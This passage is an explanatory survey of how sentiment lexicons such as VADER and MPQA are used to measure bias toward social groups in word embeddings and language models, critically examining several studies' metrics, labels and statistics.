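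VADER's ratings date from 2014 or earlier. The two short notes in vaderSentiment's *Releases* mention no revision of the word list, though that doesn't rule one out. The slang that gave VADER its advantage on tweets is also the part of its vocabulary most likely to have changed since the words were rated.

Only part of NRC VAD is more up to date. The 2025 version adds words that have become more common since 2018, as Mohammad explains in *Breaking Bad*, but the older entries keep their 2018 scores. Mohammad warns that associations change while the entries stay fixed, citing relationships between people of different races, which have lost much of their negative association over the past century. A few years will make little difference for most ordinary words. Words for social groups may change faster, so a researcher would need to know when people rated them as well as how many did.

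## How are lexicons used to measure the sentiment attached to groups and names?

Many bias researchers ignore a lexicon's score for a social group because it may be out of date or reflect the raters' prejudice. They use only the lexicon's ordinary words, such as *excellent* and *awful*, to define a scale on which a model places the group.

### Relative Negative Sentiment Bias

An early version of the method appeared in ConceptNet's cautionary tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, in which Robyn Speer built a sentiment classifier from standard word embeddings and a popular lexicon. The classifier scored "Let's go get Mexican food" much lower than the same sentence about Italian food, according to *What we learn from AI's biases* (Loukides, 2018).

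Sweeney and Najafian turned the output of such a classifier into a measure, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB). Their classifier, trained on Hu and Liu's list, is a logistic regression: it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a word's embedding and converts the sum into a probability that the word is negative. If a category such as religion has *t* identity terms and *f*(*k*ᵢ) is the probability for term *k*ᵢ, the term's share of the total is

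*p*ᵢ = *f*(*k*ᵢ) / (*f*(*k*₁) + … + *f*(*k*ₜ)).

By their definition, a fair model gives every term the same share, 1/*t*. RNSB is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, of the actual shares from equal ones:

RNSB = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*t* *p*ᵢ).

Suppose the classifier gives three groups probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and with natural logarithms

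RNSB = 0.5 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.75 + 0.25 log 0.75 ≈ 0.059.

Probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 would produce the same score, although the classifier would then rate all three groups as clearly positive. If every group's probability were 0.9, the score would be zero, the best possible result.

| Identity terms | GloVe | word2vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| National origin | 0.6225 | 0.1945 | 0.0102 |
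| Religion | 0.3692 | 0.1026 | 0.0291 |

GloVe and word2vec are widely used sets of embeddings, and ConceptNet's embeddings combine such sets with curated sources. Sweeney and Najafian describe ConceptNet's bias as an order of magnitude lower than the other two, but for religion, word2vec's score is only 3.5 times ConceptNet's. The scores in the two rows also can't be compared with each other, because the highest possible score, log *t*, depends on the number of terms.

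RNSB does not show which group is most associated with negative sentiment. In *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness* (2020), words for Islam were the most likely of the religious terms to be classified as negative in word2vec. After a correction to the embeddings, they became the least likely, but the RNSB score showed only an improvement. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) proposes a variant that averages the negative-sentiment probabilities for each group and shows the direction of the bias.

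The measure assumes that the lexicon's labels are unbiased, but the choice of words can change the score even if every label is right. Hu and Liu's list has about 2.4 times as many negative words as positive ones, so a classifier trained on it is more likely to label a word negative. If the probabilities in the example came from a classifier trained on a balanced list, training with Hu and Liu's imbalance instead would raise them to roughly 0.78, 0.51 and 0.51, and RNSB would fall from 0.059 to 0.023.

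The list's vocabulary also comes from product reviews, which rarely discuss nationalities. A nationality that appears mainly in war reports may get a high probability of negative sentiment because its embedding resembles those of words for violence, even if the reports are sympathetic to its people. Researchers still use the measure. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026), for example, applies it to emoji with different skin tones.

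### Sentiment words on axes between groups

David Rozado's *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* reverses the arrangement, building an axis from words for groups and placing the sentiment words on it. For a gender axis, Rozado adds up the embeddings of words such as *man* and *men*, does the same for *woman* and *women*, and scales each sum to a length of 1. If the results are **M** and **F**, a lexicon word *w* has the position

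position(*w*) = E(*w*) · (**F** − **M**) / |**F** − **M**|.

Rozado then correlates the words' positions with their labels. A positive correlation means that positive words tend to lie nearer the female end and negative words nearer the male end. The main lexicon contains 3,623 positive and negative words from the General Inquirer, and Rozado tests seven sets of embeddings trained on news, Wikipedia, Twitter and web pages.

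To validate the method, Rozado used four axes whose good and bad ends few people would dispute: death to life, disease to health, dictatorship to democracy, and malevolent to respectable historical figures. In each case, the lexicon's positive words tended to fall nearer the good end. This shows that the method detects strong contrasts, but the validation didn't include a pair with no expected contrast, such as forks and spoons, to test for false positives. With 3,623 words, a correlation of about 0.04 is significant at the 1% level before any correction for multiple tests, so the size of a correlation matters more than its significance.

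Most of the embeddings associated positive words with women and negative words with men, but the gender axis made from given names was close to neutral in five of the seven embeddings. Most also associated negative words with given names popular among African Americans. Youth, beauty and wealth had positive associations, while Muslims (compared with Christians) and political conservatives had negative ones. Results for sexual orientation were inconclusive.

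Rozado repeated the analysis with 16 more lexicons, and the results had an average correlation of 0.84 with one another. This is good evidence that the findings do not come from quirks of one list, but weaker evidence against a slant shared by the lists, since several of the extra ones also come from the General Inquirer.

One of the 16 lexicons was a 50-word list from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. Unlike the larger lexicons, it showed no association on the male-female axis. It also suggested a bias against religious faith, while most of the others showed a mild bias against lack of faith. Rozado concludes that such small lists can mislead. Chance alone could explain these differences, because the standard error of a correlation is about 0.14 with 50 words and 0.02 with 3,623.

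Earlier researchers probably missed so many kinds of bias mainly because they seldom looked for them. Of 28 earlier papers that Rozado surveyed, 26 mentioned gender and none mentioned political orientation. The small list probably mattered less, because it roughly agreed with the large ones on most axes. The General Inquirer list, however, showed no substantial bias against common nouns for African Americans, while many of the other lexicons showed a slight one.

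These results treat all negative words alike, although, as Rozado points out, *sufferer* invites sympathy while *uncompassionate* expresses condemnation. To separate the two kinds, Rozado compared the axes with 3,872 pairs of opposites from WordNet, a lexical database. The conservative end aligned with words for bad character, such as *intolerant* and *uncompassionate*, so sympathy for victims does not explain its association with negative words.

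Rozado also suggests that concern about bias against women in embeddings may be overstated. Sentiment alone cannot settle this, because a model that links women with *homemaker* and men with *programmer* repeats a stereotype without using a negative word. The pleasant words a model links with a group can also be stereotypes.

### The words models attach to politicians' names

Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models*, collected the names of about 250,000 politicians, had language models fill in a blank next to each name, and kept the most probable adjectives and verbs. The study covered Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Its models, including BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, had at most 570 million parameters, so the results describe a much earlier generation than the models of 2026.

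The sentiment of the English words comes from a lexicon by Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019), described in *Combining Sentiment Lexica with a Multi-View Variational Autoencoder*. The lexicon merges six lists: VADER, MPQA, Hu and Liu's list, the General Inquirer, SentiWordNet and SenticNet. These lists use different scales, so a plain average of their labels would make little sense.

The merging program, SentiVAE, treats each word as having a hidden polarity, made up of a positive, a negative and a neutral share. It assumes that every lexicon translates this polarity into its own scale, with some noise. A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks: an encoder infers hidden values from data, and a decoder tries to reproduce the data from them. SentiVAE has an encoder and a decoder for each lexicon. The encoder for lexicon *d* turns the word's label into three weights, **ω**_d,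 that add up to 1. The program then computes

**β** = (1, 1, 1) + Σ **ω**_d,

where the sum runs over the lexicons that list the word. Dividing **β** by its total gives the estimated shares.

Suppose the encoder turns a positive label into the weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If two lexicons list a word as positive, **β** is (2.8, 1.1, 1.1) and the positive share is 56%. If six lexicons list it as positive, the share is 71%. If one lexicon lists the word as positive and another lists it as negative, and the negative label's weights mirror the positive label's, the shares are 39% positive, 39% negative and 22% neutral, so the merged entry preserves the disagreement.

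Each lexicon has one vote per word, even though MPQA borrowed heavily from the General Inquirer and so the two are not independent sources. Hoyle and colleagues used versions of MPQA, the General Inquirer and Hu and Liu's list that had only positive and negative labels, so only the other three lexicons could identify neutral words.

Stańczak and colleagues justify their choice by saying that the merged lexicon outperformed both its individual sources and a simple combination of them. Hoyle and colleagues' results support the first claim. On nine text classification tasks, the better version of SentiVAE beat every individual lexicon on eight. But the simple combination, which places all the lexicons' values side by side, beat SentiVAE on five. On two of the other four tasks, the test set appears from the percentages to have had only 15 texts, so SentiVAE's lead there amounts to one or two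 texts. *Joint Emotion Label Space Modelling for Affect Lexica* (2019) likewise found that merging emotion lexicons beat the individual lists but not the simple combination. Merging still has the practical advantage of producing one polarity estimate per word.

Some of the clearest findings about politicians do not need a lexicon at all. Stańczak and colleagues measured how strongly a word *w* is associated with a gender *g* by its pointwise mutual information:

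PMI(*w*, *g*) = log [*p*(*w* | *g*) / *p*(*w*)].

In the English models, *divorced* scored 1.5 for women and -2.4 for men. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 1.5 means the models were about 4.5 times as likely to produce the word for a female politician as for politicians overall. The models also produced *beautiful*, *blonde* and *pregnant* mainly for women, and *bolshevik* and *capitalist* mainly for men.

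The lexicon matters once the researchers ask which gender gets more negative words. They fitted a model with a hidden sentiment *s*,

*p*(*w*, *g*, *s*) = *p*(*w* | *s*, *g*) *p*(*s* | *g*) *p*(*g*),

and penalised it when a word's estimated sentiment departed from the merged lexicon. They treat a close match as a sign that the method is valid. It shows that the model has learned the lexicon's view of each word, but not that this view is correct.

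The table gives the share of negative words among the 100 adjectives most strongly associated with each gender. Each figure is the baseline for the base version of multilingual BERT plus the language's estimated effect.

| Language | Male politicians | Female politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 33% |
| Chinese | 28% | 27% |
| English | 40% | 30% |
| French | 33% | 39% |
| Hindi | 30% | 35% |
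| Russian | 29% | 30% |
| Spanish | 28% | 29% |

English stands out because the adjectives for men are more often negative than those for women, and the models trained only on English mostly share this result. However, the ten adjectives most typical of negative descriptions of men in those models include *great*, *first*, *american* and *undergraduate*. Stańczak and colleagues explain that the men's words had weak associations, which let neutral words onto the negative list. The most typical positive words for women include *beautiful*, *lovely*, *sweet* and *pregnant*. A positive score based on such words is little evidence of respect for women as politicians.

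Comparing languages also assumes that the lexicons are equally good and set the boundary between negative and neutral in the same place. However, they were merged from different lists. An earlier version of the study, *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021), includes a dictionary of market sentiment for financial social media among its Chinese sources. The researchers tested each merged lexicon on whole sentences and paragraphs, where French did worst relative to a trained classifier. They took the results as a lower bound on accuracy for single words, but that accuracy could be lower, since a text's total score can be right when some of its word scores are wrong. Comparing men and women within a language is safer, because both are scored with the same lexicon.

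The study also reports that larger models were not significantly more biased. This fits the multilingual results better than the English ones. In English, the largest ALBERT model's share of negative words for men was about 10 percentage points higher than the base model's, while the share for women hardly changed.

### How much the choice of words matters

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 sets of what they call seeds, the words that define a concept in a bias test, from 18 well-known papers. In one experiment, they took several published sets of words for women and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words in embeddings trained on book reviews. The sets gave similar results for romance novels, but their results for history and biography varied so much that a researcher comparing the two genres could reach different conclusions depending on the set.

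Some of that variation arises because the word sets measure partly different things. One set begins with *woman* and *she*, while another has *nanny*, *librarians* and *socialite*. The unpleasant words, which include *cancer*, *poverty* and *jail*, pose a subtler problem. Antoniak and Mimno warn that *cancer* may come up more often for some demographic groups than for others. An association between a group and *cancer* could reflect who gets ill in the texts rather than what the writers think of that group.

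van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt Antoniak and Mimno's experiments from the published description and confirmed that results vary widely between seed sets. One proposed cause is that two sets are harder to tell apart when their words have similar meanings, as Antoniak and Mimno had found. The replication could not fully confirm this, because one of the two measures used showed almost no such pattern on the book reviews.

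This finding and Rozado's results can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Rozado found that deleting a random quarter of the words that defined the groups barely changed the results, and deleting three quarters rarely reversed a bias. But random deletion tends to leave the same kinds of words, so a list of stereotyped occupations would still consist of stereotyped occupations after losing half its words. Switching to a list that someone else made for the same concept is a harder test than deleting words at random.

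There is also evidence that embeddings contain real information about groups. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, review many studies and judge that embeddings yield valid and reliable estimates of bias. When Rozado placed occupations on a gender axis, their positions correlated with the share of women in each job. This result supports the axis, but the test used no sentiment labels, so it cannot validate a lexicon.

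### Why averaging removes only some errors

The best argument for a large lexicon is that mistakes in individual labels should cancel out over thousands of words. Suppose a word's true label is *t*ᵢ (+1 or -1), the lexicon's error is *e*ᵢ, and *a*ᵢ is how much closer the word lies to group A than to group B in the embeddings. A simple measure of the sentiment attached to A is the average of label times closeness:

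measured = (1/*N*) Σ *t*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + (1/*N*) Σ *e*ᵢ*a*ᵢ.

The first part is the true value for the *N* words, and the second comes from errors. If the lexicon reverses a random 10% of the labels, the measured value averages 80% of the true one, and it varies less around that average as the list grows. Random errors therefore tend to make a bias look smaller, and in a long list they are unlikely to create a large one.

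The cancellation fails when the errors are related to the groups. Suppose there is no true difference between A and B, but 400 of 4,000 words are wrongly negative, and each of these lies 0.1 closer to A. Each has an error of -2, so the measured value is

400 × (-2) × 0.1 / 4,000 = -0.02.

With 8,000 words and 800 such errors, the result is still -0.02. The larger list reduces chance variation, which makes the false result look more certain.

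Such errors could arise if raters outside a community misjudge its slang, or if a lexicon rates medical terms as negative and the texts mention one group mostly in connection with illness. Using more lexicons helps if their makers made different mistakes. Contradictions between the lexicons show that they did on some words, but if all 17 reflect the same prejudice, the results will too.

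## What happens when lexicon labels are the correct answers in a test of a language model's words?

Random errors in a lexicon's labels tend to cancel out over thousands of words, but not when a test gives a separate result for each word. Garg and colleagues designed two such tests and reported that 39.25% of 400 neutral words have a sentiment bias in widely used language models. That figure depends on the words being neutral, and several, such as *deadly*, are not.

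### Two tests with one answer key

Garg and colleagues attribute their 400 neutral words to MPQA. To check their methods, they also used 400 strongly positive and 400 strongly negative words from VADER. They ran both tests on 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative reviews. Their main models were two sizes of RoBERTa, a masked language model from 2019 that is far less capable than the models of 2026. They tested each size in its original form and after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task).

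The Sentiment Association Test (SAT) uses the probability of each lexicon word in a blank after "It was" at the end of a review. A word *w* counts as negative if

mean⁻(*w*) > mean⁺(*w*) + *m* × SD⁺(*w*).

Here mean⁻ and mean⁺ are the word's average probabilities after negative and positive reviews, SD⁺ is the standard deviation of its probabilities after positive reviews, and *m* sets how strict the test is. The rule for positive words is the same with the superscripts exchanged. Suppose *cheese* has an average probability of 7 in 100,000 after negative reviews and 4 in 100,000 after positive ones, with a standard deviation of 4 in 100,000 after positive reviews. If *m* is 0.5, the threshold is 6 in 100,000, so *cheese* counts as negative. If *m* is 1, the threshold rises to 8 in 100,000, so *cheese* counts as neutral.

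The check with VADER's words showed differences in the expected direction. In the original RoBERTa-base, the average positive word was more probable than the average negative word by 0.0082 after positive reviews. After negative reviews, the average negative word was more probable, but only by 0.00019, a difference about 43 times smaller. Each average covers 400 words. Garg and colleagues do not report how many of the 800 words the SAT classified correctly, which would have shown how often the test misclassifies individual words.

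The Sentiment Shift Test (SST) works by adding words to the reviews. The researchers first have the model classify each review as positive or negative, by comparing the probabilities of *great* and *terrible* in the blank. They then append a neutral word to the review 5, 10 or 15 times and classify it again. If the model now mistakes more positive reviews for negative ones, the word has a negative bias. They measure the strength of the bias by

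*q* = (1/*n*) Σ (*N*ₖ − *P*ₖ) / *K*²,

where the sum runs over the numbers of repetitions *K*, and *N*ₖ and *P*ₖ are the drops in accuracy on the negative and positive reviews. Suppose five repetitions of a word lower the accuracy on negative reviews from 90% to 80% and raise it on positive reviews from 85% to 90%. Then *N*ₖ is 10, *P*ₖ is -5, and the word gets 15/25 = 0.6 towards its sum. The same change after 15 repetitions would add only a ninth as much.

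The published scores can't be in percentage points. A word that reversed the model's answer on every review would score at most about 11 in either direction, yet *deadly* scores -36.74 in the original RoBERTa-base. Garg and colleagues may have counted reviews instead of calculating percentages. The scores can still rank the words, but the size of a score has no clear meaning.

### From one biased word to 375

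The table adds up the shares of neutral words that each test classed as positive or negative.

| Model | SAT, *m* = 0.5 | SAT, *m* = 1 | SAT, *m* = 1.5 | SST, *K* = 5 | SST, *K* = 10 | SST, *K* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 17.75% | 4% | 0.75% | 88% | 92% | 93.7% |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 38% | 24.25% | 16.25% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 75% |
| RoBERTa-large | 12.75% | 2.25% | 0.25% | 86.4% | 83.2% | 81.5% |
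| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 30.75% | 16.75% | 9% | 89.3% | 89.9% | 88.8% |

Depending on the model, the test and the setting, the number of biased words ranges from one (*bacterial*) to about 375 of the 400. None of these combinations gives 39.25%, and Garg and colleagues do not explain how they calculated that figure. The closest result is 38%, for the fine-tuned RoBERTa-base at the loosest SAT setting.

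The tests also differ in the direction of bias they find. At the loosest setting, the SAT found 68 negative words and three positive ones in the original RoBERTa-base. The SST, with five repetitions, classed 31% of the same words as negative and 57% as positive. Positive words outnumber negative ones in 11 of the 12 SST results and in none of the SAT results.

Part of the SAT's negative lean may arise because the probabilities of all the words in a model's vocabulary add up to 1. If the model puts a lot of probability on words like *great* after a favourable review, less remains for other words, including *cheese* and *tires*. Those words would then look negative without having any negative association. The check with VADER's words fits this explanation, since the positive words had by far the larger lead.

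A different weakness of the SST is that Garg and colleagues describe no minimum change in accuracy. A word that makes the model slightly more likely to answer *great* will raise accuracy on positive reviews and lower it on negative ones, and almost any addition to a text will make one answer or the other more likely. They suggest that the truly neutral words are those that move both accuracies in the same direction, but only 2.25% of words did so in the RoBERTa-large models. They also report no comparison with a meaningless addition, such as a repeated comma, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from the word and how much from repeating anything five times in a row.

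Their conclusion that fine-tuning can increase the bias has mixed support. In the SAT, they report 268% more biased words for RoBERTa-large after fine-tuning. That figure is the average of two increases, from one positive word to five (400%) and from 50 negative words to 118 (136%). The total number of biased words rose by 141%, from 51 to 123. In the SST, fine-tuning reduced the biased share for RoBERTa-base at all three settings and increased it only for RoBERTa-large.

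The wording of the prompt also affects the prediction. Garg and colleagues tried "the review was" and "I … it" around the blank, found that the added context dominated the prediction, and kept "It was" for all their experiments. Ordinary sentences have much more context, so a lean that appears after "It was" may have little effect on how a model processes normal text.

### The words that failed

The negative words in the published lists include *deadly*, *plight*, *adversity* and *overweight*, and the positive ones include *precious*. All five had a neutral gold label. Dictionary.com defines the noun *plight* as a situation, "especially an unfavorable or unfortunate one", so a model that treats the word as negative has learned its meaning. *Deadly* has the most extreme strength score of all the words listed for RoBERTa-base, both before and after fine-tuning, so the test counts the model's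 knowledge that *deadly* is negative as its clearest bias.

Other words have harmless main senses but unfavourable uses in reviews. Critics call a failed film a turkey and a sentimental one cheesy, and *vanilla* can mean unexciting. *Bacterial* is alarming in a restaurant review. Garg and colleagues did not examine which sense the models had picked up, so this is an interpretation, but a blank after "It was" calls for a judgement, which makes these senses more likely than the ones a food shop would use.

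Some results are harder to explain away because *carrots*, *tires* and *rural* have no obvious unfavourable sense. *Rural* came out negative in the fine-tuned RoBERTa-base even at the strictest SAT setting. The word describes places and the people who live in them, so a model that classifies it as negative could treat those people unfairly. The tests may well have found a real bias here, but the headline figure gives *rural* the same weight as *deadly*.

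The source of the neutral labels is unclear. Garg and colleagues cite version 3.0 of the MPQA opinion corpus, which, according to MPQA's release page, added the entities and events that sentiments are about. The corpus has no ready-made list of neutral words, so someone had to derive one, but Garg and colleagues don't describe how. The corpus is also easy to confuse with the MPQA lexicon. For example, on the file-sharing site of KNIME, a data analysis company, a user offers positive and negative lists with "MPQA-OpinionCorpus" in their file names.

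The words give mixed evidence about whether the labels come from a lexicon or from text. *Speculation*, *notion* and *quite* would fit in a lexicon of subjectivity clues, but *cheese*, *December* and *Jordanian* would not. Capitalised forms such as *PEOPLE* and *Tours* look as if a program had taken them from running text, and the list includes *ander*, which is not an English word. If the labels do come from text, *deadly* could be neutral for the same reason as *condemned* in the sentence about the school building, and the error would not be evidence against the MPQA lexicon.

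### Does agreement show that the bias is real?

Garg and colleagues defend their results by pointing out that the models agree with each other and so do the two tests. In the SST, at least two models shared 70.6% of the positive words and 56.8% of the negative ones. The two tests shared all the positive words and 70% of the negative ones, counting a word if any model flagged it. These must be shares of the SAT's words, because the SST flagged far more.

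The SAT found only 12 different positive words across the four models, while the SST classed 63% of all the neutral words as positive in RoBERTa-large alone. Most of the 12 would therefore be on the SST's list just by chance.

The 70% for negative words is also hard to interpret. With five repetitions, the SST's negative shares for the four models add up to about 117%. If *U* is the share of words that at least one model flagged, and 56.8% of those were flagged by two or more, then

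*U* + 0.568*U* ≤ 117%,

so *U* is at most about 75%. It is at least 45%, the share for the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on its own. Words drawn at random would therefore be on the SST's negative list between 45% and 75% of the time, and an overlap of 70% could be well above chance or no better than it.

A comparison within the fine-tuned RoBERTa-base gives better evidence. Garg and colleagues ranked the model's negative words by their SST scores. Of the 50 strongest, 38 were also negative in the SAT, compared with 28 of the 50 weakest. The SAT classed only 36% of all the neutral words as negative in this model, so both results are clearly above chance if Garg and colleagues used the same model's list. The difference between 38 and 28 is in the expected direction but only borderline statistically significant.

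Results for individual words are less consistent. For the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, *familiar* is first on both the SAT's list of negative words and the SST's list of positive words. *Vanilla* is negative in the SAT for RoBERTa-base and positive in the SST for the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. Within the SST, *systematic* is negative for RoBERTa-large and positive for the fine-tuned RoBERTa-base. A researcher who wanted to correct a model's treatment of these words would not know whether to make it more positive or more negative.

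Even perfect agreement could not show that the models are biased. If *deadly* is a negative word, every competent model should treat it as negative and every sound test should detect that. Wrong gold labels would therefore produce the same agreement that Garg and colleagues cite as proof of bias.

Later models agree closely about valence. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight language models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, five times each. They then split the variation in the ratings into parts, including differences between words that all the models shared and differences specific to how one model rated particular words. These model-specific differences made up 34% of the variation for how strongly a word is associated with a gender, but only 4.8% for valence, the lowest of all the scales. Models from eight organisations evidently learn much the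 same valences. They could have learned English well or absorbed the same prejudices, and only an independent standard can distinguish these explanations.

### How much of the 39.25% could come from wrong labels?

Suppose a share *c* of the neutral labels is wrong. Let *d* be the share of wrongly labeled words that the test flags as biased, and *b* the share of truly neutral words that it flags. Then

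flagged share = (1 − *c*)*b* + *cd*,

and solving for *b* gives

*b* = (flagged share − *cd*) / (1 − *c*).

If a fifth of the labels are wrong and the test flags 90% of the mislabeled words, *b* is (0.3925 − 0.18) / 0.8, or about 27%. The table shows *b* for other values.

| Share of neutral labels that are wrong (*c*) | *b* if *d* = 0.9 | *b* if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 39% |
| 10% | 34% | 38% |
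| 20% | 27% | 37% |
| 30% | 18% | 35% |
| 40% | 5% | 32% |

The values of *c* and *d* are assumptions, since nobody has measured either for these 400 words. *Deadly* and *plight* show that *c* is above zero, but the share of wrong labels in the published lists would be a poor estimate for the whole set, because those lists contain the words with the strongest results, where wrong labels are most likely to appear. If *d* is 0.9, about 44% of the labels would have to be wrong to explain the entire headline figure. That seems like a lot, even for a list with questionable labels such as the one for *adversity*.

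The table also shows that *d* matters as much as *c*. If the test flags only half of the wrongly labeled words, most of the finding would hold even if 40% of the labels were wrong. Garg and colleagues could have estimated *d* by counting how many of their 800 VADER words the tests identified as positive or negative. The true value would probably be somewhat lower than this estimate, because *judgement* is milder than the words at the ends of VADER's scale.

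For current models, *d* is likely to be high. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of large groups of people. For valence, the correlation was 0.89 on a set of images, and results for the words in ANEW were similar. A model whose ratings match people's this closely will rarely treat a word like *plight* as neutral. A faulty answer key therefore makes models that are better at English appear more biased.

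Wrong neutral labels could also partly explain the fine-tuning result. If fine-tuning made RoBERTa better at recognising sentiment, it would also have made the model more likely to assign sentiment to words wrongly labelled neutral. The larger number of biased words in the SAT would then partly reflect improvement. Fine-tuning could equally have taught the model to assign sentiment to words whether or not they carry any, and the published figures don't show which happened.

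A low *b* would not show that the model is free of unfair bias either. It counts every truly neutral word that the test flags, including words flagged by mistake and words with a second meaning, like *turkey*. It also gives all words equal weight, although one unfair bias against *rural* could do more harm than ten against words like *carrots*.

### Newer models and posts labeled by people

A researcher can avoid word labels by using people's judgments of whole texts. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) did this to measure what they call polarity association bias, a model's tendency to link certain words or situations with positive or negative sentiment whatever the text expresses. They took 7,323 tweets from SemEval-2017 and 12,748 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, all of which human annotators had labeled neutral. They asked five language models from 2023 and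 2024 whether each post was negative, neutral or positive.

For comparison, they tested a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the tweets. The table shows how often each model classified a neutral post as positive or negative.

| Model | Tweets called positive | Tweets called negative | Comments called positive | Comments called negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on tweets | 14.3% | 13.0% | 14.0% | 43.2% |
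| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 49.2% | 26.5% | 26.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 54.7% | 35.5% | 25.8% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 39.6% | 39.1% | 10.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1% | 33.3% | 17.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5% | 21.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |

The five newer models misjudged 62.5% to 90.2% of the neutral tweets and 71.6% to 91.3% of the neutral comments. Models fine-tuned on the tweets misjudged only 27.3% of the neutral tweets, and models fine-tuned on the comments misjudged only 21.0% of the neutral comments. Chen and colleagues use these two lower rates to allow for errors in the human labels.

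On a sample of 3,000 tweets, Chen and colleagues report an F1 of 0.59 for Llama 3 on the neutral class. A model has to recognise at least 42% of the neutral tweets to reach that score, but Llama 3.1 recognised only 24% in the main experiment. The two experiments may have used different versions or settings, which would explain the discrepancy. If so, the error rates depend on such details more than the main results suggest.

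To find out which kinds of words were associated with errors, the researchers used LIWC, which sorts words into categories such as family, work and money. For each of 24 categories, they calculated the percentage of each post's words in that category. They grouped posts with similar percentages, gave every post the error rate of its group, and correlated the percentages with the error rates. Work words correlated with negative errors in DeepSeek (0.77), and leisure words with positive errors in Gemma (0.74). People supplied the correct answers and LIWC only grouped the words, so a misplaced word in LIWC could distort a correlation but could not cause a model's right answer to be marked wrong, as a wrong label can in the tests by Garg and colleagues.

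The correlations look stronger than the underlying relationship because giving every post its group's error rate removes the differences between posts within a group. If the error rate rose steadily from 70% in the group with the fewest work words to 74% in the group with the most, the correlation would be close to 1, but counting work words would hardly help predict whether the model will misjudge a given post. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't show that the words cause the errors. The correlation between religious words and negative errors in Gemma even changes sign, from 0.34 on the tweets to -0.58 on the comments.

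They also conclude that the prompt matters little, because the error rates varied by only four to six points between their six prompts, but those prompts differed mainly in the order of the three labels. Larger changes to the prompt had larger effects in other studies. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model's F1 on neutral posts was 0.64 with a basic prompt, 0.77 when the prompt included several worked examples, and 0.42 when it asked for step-by-step reasoning without examples. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini often called neutral tweets about research positive if the prompt did not list the possible categories. A bias fixed in the model's knowledge of words should not change this much with the instructions. Some of the errors probably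 arise because the model has to guess how much sentiment a post can contain and still count as neutral.

The fine-tuned RoBERTa's results support this explanation. It misjudged 27.3% of neutral posts in the collection it had trained on and 57.2% in the other. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning hides a bias that reappears on unfamiliar text. But RoBERTa may instead have learned one group of annotators' standard for neutral posts, while a second group used a different standard. The two collections also define "neutral" differently, since GoEmotions uses it for comments without a recognisable emotion.

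People also disagree about which sentences are neutral. For *NEPSEE*, Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) had two annotators independently label 5,614 Nepali sentences from tweets. Where both gave an answer, they chose opposite polarities for only 2.4% of the sentences, but one used "neutral" for 45.0% and the other for 29.5%. The second annotator labeled 1,934 sentences positive, and the first labeled 47% of these neutral. If either annotator's labels had been used as the correct answers, the other would have appeared heavily biased.

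Baral and colleagues kept only sentences whose polarity both annotators agreed on, removing 1,704 on which the annotators disagreed. On 479 of the remaining sentences, Claude Opus 5.5 reached an average F1 of 0.896 over the three classes, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 0.891. Even if Claude scored perfectly on the positive and negative sentences, its F1 on the neutral ones must have been at least 0.69. GPT-4's was 0.54 in the sample of English tweets. The sentences the researchers kept are easier than average, but calling a model wrong would be least justified on the sentences they removed.

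Newer models still make such errors on difficult text. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) examines Bangla comments about the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh. In its error analysis, the model labelled 895 neutral comments as negative and 356 as positive. Random labelling errors are unlikely to explain this 2.5 to 1 ratio, but it could arise if the annotators had a higher threshold than the model for calling a political comment negative.

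## What does VADER show when it scores text that a model has written?

Researchers usually prompt the model about different groups, score each output with VADER, and compare the groups' average scores or their shares of positive and negative outputs. They do not need a correct label for every word or post. VADER measures the tone of the text, and researchers interpret a difference in tone as a difference in how the model treats the groups.

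*Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (Wald and Pfahler, 2023) is a typical example. Wald and Pfahler fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small open model, on posts from six online communities, producing six new models. They gave the original and the new models 266 prompts, such as "What is your opinion on" followed by the name of a group. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, which produced 93,100 texts. The original GPT-Neo's average VADER score was 0.344 for women, 0.261 for men and 0.224 for transgender people. Wald and Pfahler call a model biased if two such averages are unequal. This definition is too strict, since chance alone makes almost any two averages differ a little.

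### BOLD and its check against human raters

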